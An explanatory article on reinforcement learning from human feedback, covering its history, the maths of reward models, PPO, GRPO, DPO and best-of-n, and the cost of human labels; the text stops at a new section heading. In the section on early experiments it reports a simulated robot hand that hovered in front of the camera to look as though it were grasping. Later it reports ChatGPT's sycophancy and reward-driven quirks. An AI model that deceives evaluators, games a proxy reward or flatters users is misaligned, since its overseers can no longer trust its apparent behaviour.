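# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its cost, its limits and the cheaper signals proposed to replace it

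## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its best-known form, people read pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better answer in each pair. A second model learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used versions of the method on their own models. Developers use RLHF because the earlier stages of training teach a model to reproduce text, which overlaps a great deal with giving good answers but is a different goal.

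### Predicting text and imitating answers

The developer first pretrains a neural network on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The network also learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because they help with prediction.

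Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model from Meta that received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. This output is acceptable by the standard of pretraining, since many web pages ramble like that. The problem is the pretraining objective, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

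The obvious fix is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers. People write answers to a set of prompts, or the developer takes answers from an existing model, and training continues on these examples with the same next-token objective as before. A few thousand examples can substantially change how a model responds, so that it answers a question and then stops.

The objective is still imitation, though. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. OpenAI (2022), in the post that launched ChatGPT, added that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the person writing the example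 knows. If the writer includes the date of an obscure battle, a model that doesn't know the date can learn only to answer questions about obscure battles with a confident date.

Example answers also don't show a model what to avoid. According to the online text of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model token by token towards one particular answer, while RLHF works on whole answers and indicates which are better and which the model should stop giving.

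### A reward that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *policy* is the rule for whether to turn the heater on at each temperature. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random, so the temperature swings. After each stretch of trial and error, an *update* changes the policy so that choices that led to reward become more likely. After enough updates, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold.

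For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the update makes similar answers more or less probable. In the standard set-up, the whole answer counts as one action with one reward. This makes the problem simpler in some ways than the thermostat's, where each choice changes the temperature at which the next choice is made.

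The hard part is specifying the reward. The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but nobody has managed to write one for a helpful reply. The RLHF Book compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Both advise practice and rest, but one is brusque and the other kind. A formula could count the words, check the spelling and look for the advice, and still miss most of the difference. Most people would see it at once and could say which reply they would rather have received.

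Summarisation offers a fairer test because researchers already had a formula for judging summaries. ROUGE, a standard metric, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. Critics had long complained that it tracked human judgements poorly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward on people's choices between summaries, then compared summaries optimised for that reward with summaries optimised for ROUGE. People preferred those optimised for the learned reward.

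People can often judge an answer even when they cannot state the rule behind their judgement, but they cannot judge answers as fast as reinforcement learning requires. Training may involve hundreds of thousands of answers, and nobody can grade them in advance because they change with every update. RLHF therefore uses a *reward model*. The developer pays annotators to make a limited number of comparisons between answers, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons to score all the other answers.

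### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had experimented with human ratings as a reward since the 2000s, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, hid the true reward from the learning system and showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person said which clip looked better, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the policy learned to raise the predicted reward, and people kept comparing new clips as the policy improved. The team asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

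On eight simulated robot tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons it learned a good deal on most of them. In one, a driving game, it did better than training on the true reward, because the annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, while the game's own score came too rarely to learn from. In another, *Qbert*, it never got past the first level. Each result with real people came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

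In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip and land upright from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. No benchmark supplied a reward for backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, which produced a clumsier flip.

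The same work found two failures that later recurred in other forms. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and volleyed endlessly. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it had a grip. The error in that case came from the human judgement rather than the reward model.

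Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language by training models to summarise Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Annotators compared summaries, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score well on the reward model. The results suggested that feedback could make up for a large difference in model size. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the original writers' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the gain came from length, because annotators liked longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate of a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, from 70% to 65%. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which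 they had received no feedback, so the reward model had presumably learned something more general than the conventions of Reddit.

Both projects handled one task at a time. InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in January 2022, applied the method to whatever its customers asked for, from brainstorming to rewriting, and annotators preferred its answers to those of a far larger model without such training. This turned RLHF from a technique for particular problems into a general finishing stage for language models. Ouyang and colleagues said the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and did not claim that it captured human values more broadly.

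ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said it had used the same training methods with slight differences in data collection, so the model was new mainly in its conversational format and public access. In the launch post, OpenAI also said that the model was often too wordy, partly because the people who compared its answers preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

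In all of these projects, training raised a *proxy*, a quantity people measure because they cannot measure the thing they care about. Nobody can directly measure how good a summary is, for example, so an annotator's quick choice serves as a proxy for its quality, and the reward model's prediction serves as a proxy for that choice.

Proxies are unavoidable and usually work well until someone tries hard to optimise them. Suppose a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved. She cannot observe this directly, but she can see how long calls last, and her best staff finish quickly because they know the products. So she pays a bonus for short calls. Within a month, staff are passing difficult callers to other departments or cutting them off. The average call is shorter than ever, but the same people keep ringing back. Call length was informative only while nobody had a reason to manipulate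 it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Reinforcement learning deliberately makes a measure the target and optimises a model against it over a very large number of updates. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the summarisation paper, called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" and reported that optimising it far enough made the summaries worse. Goodhart's law does not specify how far is too far. That depends on the proxy and has to be found by experiment.

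### One signal among several

By 2026 RLHF is one part of *post-training*, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

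The share of training compute used after pretraining has grown considerably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute of pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, the figure for reinforcement learning was about 5%. Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, judges that reinforcement learning on balance now takes more compute than pretraining. One of his examples, a model called Beam, had under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same type, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours. Most of this growth has been in tasks that software can set and check, so it is a poor guide to how much human judgement developers now collect.

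Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, argued in a late 2025 interview, Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, that human feedback and verifiable rewards share their mathematics but differ in their data and, above all, in how far the signal can be trusted. A preference can't be checked the way a mathematical answer can. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, describes reward models trained on preferences as applicable almost anywhere but hard to interpret, and automatic checks as reliable but limited to tasks with a checkable outcome. Many of the things people ask of an assistant have no such outcome. After its long training on reasoning problems, DeepSeek R1 went through a final stage that combined automatic checks with preference reward models.

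OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It explains that the company's reinforcement learning draws on "reward signals from a variety of sources". The model writes responses to a prompt, and training uses the signals to rate them and makes higher-rated responses more likely. The criteria include whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behaviour.

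Someone has to choose those weights, and there is no formula for that either, so the original difficulty of writing down what a good answer is remains. Even a signal with a small weight or a narrow scope can affect a model's behaviour. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for one optional "Nerdy" personality. That reward scored answers with the creatures above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to responses outside it.

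OpenAI's investigators traced an odd behaviour back to the training that had reinforced it and the score that had favoured it. In RLHF, the score comes from human judgements, and training the model to raise it produces the behaviour users see. A cheaper signal changes who or what makes the judgements, but training optimises the resulting score just as strongly.

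## How comparisons become a score and the score changes the model

Once the annotators have finished, RLHF involves two computations. The first turns their comparisons into a reward model. The second uses that reward model and a large set of prompts to produce a new policy. Each rests on a one-line formula. Most of the methods known by abbreviations (PPO, GRPO, DPO) are different ways of reaching the same solution, or one near it.

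### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The network reads a prompt followed by a complete answer and outputs this number as the score, r.

The training data contain choices rather than scores, so the developer needs a rule that converts two scores into the probability of a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

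P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The lead is 0.8, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 0.69. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

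loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 0.69 probability of being preferred to answer B. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator picks A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator picks B. The training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 0.69 if the annotator picks B. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore changes it very little.

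The gap between two answers' scores depends on how often people choose one over the other, so annotators don't have to say how much better it is. If they pick A over B in 69 of 100 similar cases, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project whose interface did record the strength of each preference. The team discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The formula can't represent circular preferences, because no three scores will fit if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

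Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so 101.2 and 100.4 work as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The developer could even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only in this way imply the same choices and lead to the same best policy. A score of 1.2 by itself therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or that a poem with 1.2 is better than tax advice with 0.4, since nobody compared the two. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point for InstructGPT by shifting all the scores until the annotators' own example answers averaged 0, which doesn't affect the comparisons.

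The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one, and this prediction can be checked. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their reward model scores, then counted how often the annotator had picked the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, the results matched the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. Accuracy fell when both answers had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them.

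### The objective and its exact solution

Given a score for any answer, the obvious next step is to train the policy to get the highest score it can. Developers hold back from this because the reward model learned from a particular range of answers and is reliable only near it. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(y) − β × KL(π, ref)

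Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives it, and ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to give answers that the reference model rarely gives. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

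This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt: a vague one, a decent one and an excellent one.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
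|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Decent | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. The decent answer is now slightly more probable than the excellent one, because the reference model seldom gave the excellent one. Average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30. At β = 0.25 the penalty on divergence is smaller, so the average reward reaches 1.94, the divergence rises to 2.02, and the probability of the vague answer falls close to zero.

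The best policy at β = 1 gives the excellent answer only about a third of the time. Always giving it would earn a reward of 2, but the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for a net result of −0.30. Leaving the model unchanged nets 0.5, and the policy in the table nets 0.77.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that nothing can do better. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) For any policy whatever, the objective can be rearranged into

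β × log Z − β × KL(π, best policy)

where "best policy" is the one given by the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the policy at all. The second subtracts a divergence, which can't be negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the formula gives the maximum, and no other policy reaches it.

The solution multiplies the reference model's existing probabilities. If the reference model would almost never write a certain answer, only a very large reward or a very small β can make that answer common. When β is zero, the penalty disappears. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that the policy then has an incentive to put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. A policy that did so would always give the same reply to a given prompt, which is rarely desirable in a chatbot.

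Developers have often set β very low. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and noted that, since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty was less than 0.1 and might have been unnecessary. A score difference of 0.1 moves a Bradley–Terry prediction from 50% to about 52%. With a β that small, the exact solution would put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answers, so these policies presumably stayed close to the reference model because training stopped long before it reached that solution. Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

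### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. The developer therefore has to sample answers and approach the solution through many small updates.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, reduces these updates to a product of two things, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to make an answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

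The raw reward is a poor choice for weighting the update. Suppose three answers to a prompt score 5, 6 and 7. Because all three scores are positive, the update would push the model towards all three answers, including the worst, even though the reward's zero point is arbitrary. Training works better with the *advantage*, which is the reward minus the expected reward. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how they limit the change from a single update.

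Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm behind InstructGPT and most of the early work. It uses a *value model*, another large network, to estimate the expected reward from an unfinished answer. If the finished answer scores higher than the estimate, the tokens from that point on get a positive advantage. The reward includes a KL penalty at every token, but it usually includes the reward model's score only at the last one.

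PPO limits the size of an update by comparing the policy with its own recent past. For each token it computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability at the time the policy wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where clipping holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε commonly at 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.50 and turned out well. Training gains by raising its probability to 0.60 and gains nothing by going further. For a token that turned out badly, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.40. The minimum in the formula handles the case where an update has gone the wrong way: if the bad token has somehow risen to 0.70, the clip doesn't apply and the full penalty still pushes it down.

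*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clip to allow several training steps on each batch of samples, which often wrecked the policy when done without a limit. The paper compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The clipped version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

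The clip and the KL penalty in RLHF are easy to confuse. The clip restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative change because it grows as the policy diverges from the reference model.

PPO is a lot of machinery. Lambert counts four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, calls the process unstable and highly sensitive to its settings. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of the value model, typically about as large as the policy itself. The policy writes a whole group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average serves as the expected reward:

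advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers get rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss.

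The drawback is that this method requires more sampling. DeepSeek used a set of about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each question. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on a school-level benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a competition-level one. DeepSeek made only one update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was still exactly 1 at each update and the clip had no effect.

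GRPO's solution differs slightly from the formula above. In the standard objective, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In GRPO, rewards of 0, 10, 10 and 20 give exactly the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 2, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale. The balance between reward and divergence then depends on how much the rewards vary within a group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that as the policy concentrates on a single answer, this variation shrinks and the KL penalty has less weight relative to the reward.

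Some developers leave the penalty out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, drops it when training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, where a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Leaving it out is easier to defend there than in RLHF because, unlike a reward model, a checker that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't become less accurate when the policy starts writing in an unfamiliar way.

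### Best-of-n: choosing without training

Best-of-n sampling gets higher-scoring answers without changing the policy. The reference model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

This also shifts the probabilities. With the three answers in the table and n = 4, the excellent answer wins if it appears at least once in four draws, which has probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.34. The vague answer wins only if all four draws are vague, which has probability 0.13. The decent answer wins with the remaining probability, 0.53. The average reward is 1.21, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.52.

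Researchers often quote a formula for that divergence, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound and gives cases where the true figure is well below it. With only three possible answers, a large gap is inevitable as n grows, because the formula increases without limit while the divergence here can't exceed 2.30, even if the excellent answer wins every time.

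At the same divergence, the exact solution does slightly better than best-of-n. Setting β to about 0.75 gives a KL divergence of 0.52, the same as best-of-4, but an average reward of 1.26 rather than 1.21. The exact solution can't do worse, because, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, varying β gives the policies with the best possible reward at each level of divergence. Best-of-n has no training run that could become unstable, but the developer has to generate n answers to every question for as long as the product runs. Rafailov and colleagues found that on a dialogue task the benefit levelled off only at around 128 answers.

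### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution and reads it backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β × log Z

Z is as impossible to compute as before. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

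loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(π(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected)/ref(rejected)))

The three-answer example confirms this. At β = 1, the best policy gives the excellent answer 3.43 times its reference probability and the decent answer 1.26 times. The logarithms of those ratios, 1.23 and 0.23, differ by exactly 1, as do the original rewards of 2 and 1. Each logarithm is lower than its reward by log Z, or 0.77, but this shift doesn't matter, by the argument about differences.

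Training is then almost ordinary supervised learning. For each comparison, the developer computes the probability of both answers under the policy and the reference model, then updates the policy to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in reward model training, the update is larger when the policy's implied ranking is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The policy writes no answers during training, and the method needs no value model or separate reward model.

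The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. The two methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the best solution. On the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

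The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find settings at which it beat the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128, which is a good result for a method that needs much less compute, but the experiment didn't compare DPO with a well-tuned PPO run.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler implementation and more stable training. These are real savings in computing and engineering. DPO removes the separate reward model but still needs people to compare answers, since every term in its loss refers to a chosen answer and a rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues could test DPO on summaries and dialogue without hiring anyone to compare training answers because other teams had already paid for the comparisons, including 170,000 dialogues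 from Anthropic.

DPO also learns only from the pairs of answers in its dataset, which other models may have written. Between rounds of training, a developer can collect new comparisons, but *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that in practice pipelines that do this still rely mostly on old comparisons, which cover only some of the answers the policy could give.

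### A full run: InstructGPT

InstructGPT's models are long obsolete, but Ouyang and colleagues reported their numbers in unusual detail, and their three-step design became the template for later work. About 40 contractors did the human work.

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote nearly 90% of those prompts themselves, because OpenAI's customers didn't yet routinely give models instructions. OpenAI then trained the reward model using about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking produces comparisons efficiently, since four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs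 from a prompt in the same training batch solved the problem.

The third step was PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels. The policy generated some 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored every one. Policies of all three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, used the same reward model, which had 6 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable in training and would have made PPO require far more compute.

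PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β didn't fully fix this and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better, and the final models used this method.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. An InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters also beat the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

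Ouyang and colleagues tested whether contractors might prefer InstructGPT only because it had been trained to their own taste. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors at a time. These models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. Most of what a reward model learned therefore applied to new people, at least to those OpenAI had hired through the same agencies.

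Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from the supervised model, before any reinforcement learning. A developer can repeat the process indefinitely, using comparisons of the latest policy's answers to train a new reward model and then a new policy, but OpenAI did this only to a small extent.

### Fresh comparisons every week

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made repeated rounds of comparisons central to their method. They began with answers from a 52-billion-parameter model that had not been trained with RLHF, collecting 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used best-of-n, usually with n = 16, to produce better answers for people to compare. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm. Over about five weeks, they then collected another 22,000 helpfulness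 comparisons from models trained with RLHF, replacing the models roughly once a week.

In each round, the team trained the best policy it could, and annotators chatted with it and chose between two answers at every turn. The team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and trained new policies against those models. RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, which would have left annotators with little to choose between, so the team used several versions of the policy at once.

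New comparisons of the policy's latest answers help because they cover a range of answers mostly missing from the reward model's earlier training data. A reward model trained only on an early model's output is good at telling poor answers from fair ones. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers that score higher than almost anything in that data, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable.

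The project's data fit this account. The final reward model picked the annotator's choice in 74% of comparisons from the base set, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the RLHF models. As the answers improved, the distinctions between them became finer, and a reward model trained without good answers would have had no chance to learn those distinctions.

Annotators clearly preferred the policy from the weekly process to the earlier one. That policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test. They trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Annotators preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which rules out the amount of data as the explanation. The test doesn't isolate the effect of weekly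 updating, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n, which also supplies better answers to compare. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may also have improved over the months.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems in which the loop has worked. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version with GRPO that kept updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in to help it retain its earlier training. At each round, DeepSeek also made the current policy the new reference model. This resets the KL penalty to zero, so the total drift from the original model can keep growing.

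The drawback is that annotators must keep labelling. *RLHF Deciphered* describes the repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow. One response is to choose the comparisons more carefully. In the usual loop, annotators see whatever pairs the policy produces, including many whose outcome the reward model could have predicted. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that updates both the reward model and the policy as choices come in, and selects new comparisons based on where the reward model is uncertain. With Google's Gemma models, it used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional RLHF trained on 200,000. The paper projects that the advantage will grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but it extrapolates that figure from much smaller runs.

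## What human feedback costs in money and time

Google DeepMind's tenfold cut in labels saves little if each label costs a few cents, but a great deal if each takes a specialist half an hour. RLHF projects have used both kinds of label. Developers also pay for guidelines, checking and labels they later discard, and they spend weeks waiting.

### The price of one comparison

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which compared human annotators with an AI judge, gave an early estimate of $0.67 for having one person compare two summaries of a Reddit post. The annotator had to read about 304 words, and Google Cloud's annotation service then charged about $0.11 per 50 words. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that this left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and asking several people about the same pair.

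A price per word works for short summaries, but for harder material it makes more sense to multiply an hourly wage by the time a judgement takes. Reviewers of ChatGPT conversations earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays reporting by the technology site 404 Media. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to work on AI models, put its average pay at more than $85 an hour in October 2025.

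| What the annotator compares | Time | Hourly pay | Wages per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short video clips of a simulated robot | 4 seconds | $50 | $0.06 |
| Two chatbot answers to an everyday question | 5 minutes | $50 | $4.17 |
| Two answers to a specialist problem | 30 minutes | $85 | $42.50 |

The first time in the table is typical of Christiano and colleagues' annotators, and the other two are assumptions. Pay varies by less than a factor of two, but the cost of a comparison varies by a factor of more than 700, almost entirely because some comparisons take much longer to read and judge. A comparison also costs more when the annotator has to come up with the question or talk with the model before choosing, and the company that supplies the annotators adds a margin.

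### From single labels to contracts

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons. At $0.67 each, they would have cost about $950,000. The real cost was probably much higher, because Meta's annotators wrote the prompts themselves and many dialogues had several turns.

Developers usually buy labels in bulk. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer should expect to discard more of the data from the first weeks, when buyer and supplier are still working out what they want from the annotators. If the six deliveries are the same size and the first two are unusable, each remaining label costs 50% more than the contract price suggests. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars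 on preference data that never went into a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the work.

The companies that supply human data have become large businesses. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its better-known rival, Scale AI. In October 2025, Mercor said it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them a total of over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor. Most of them must therefore work a few hours a week or wait between projects.

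These revenues overstate spending on comparisons because the same companies also sell example answers, difficult problems with solutions, and tests of finished models. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, developers now mainly want people to write prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. No published figure separates spending on comparisons from the rest.

### Disagreement and the price of a second opinion

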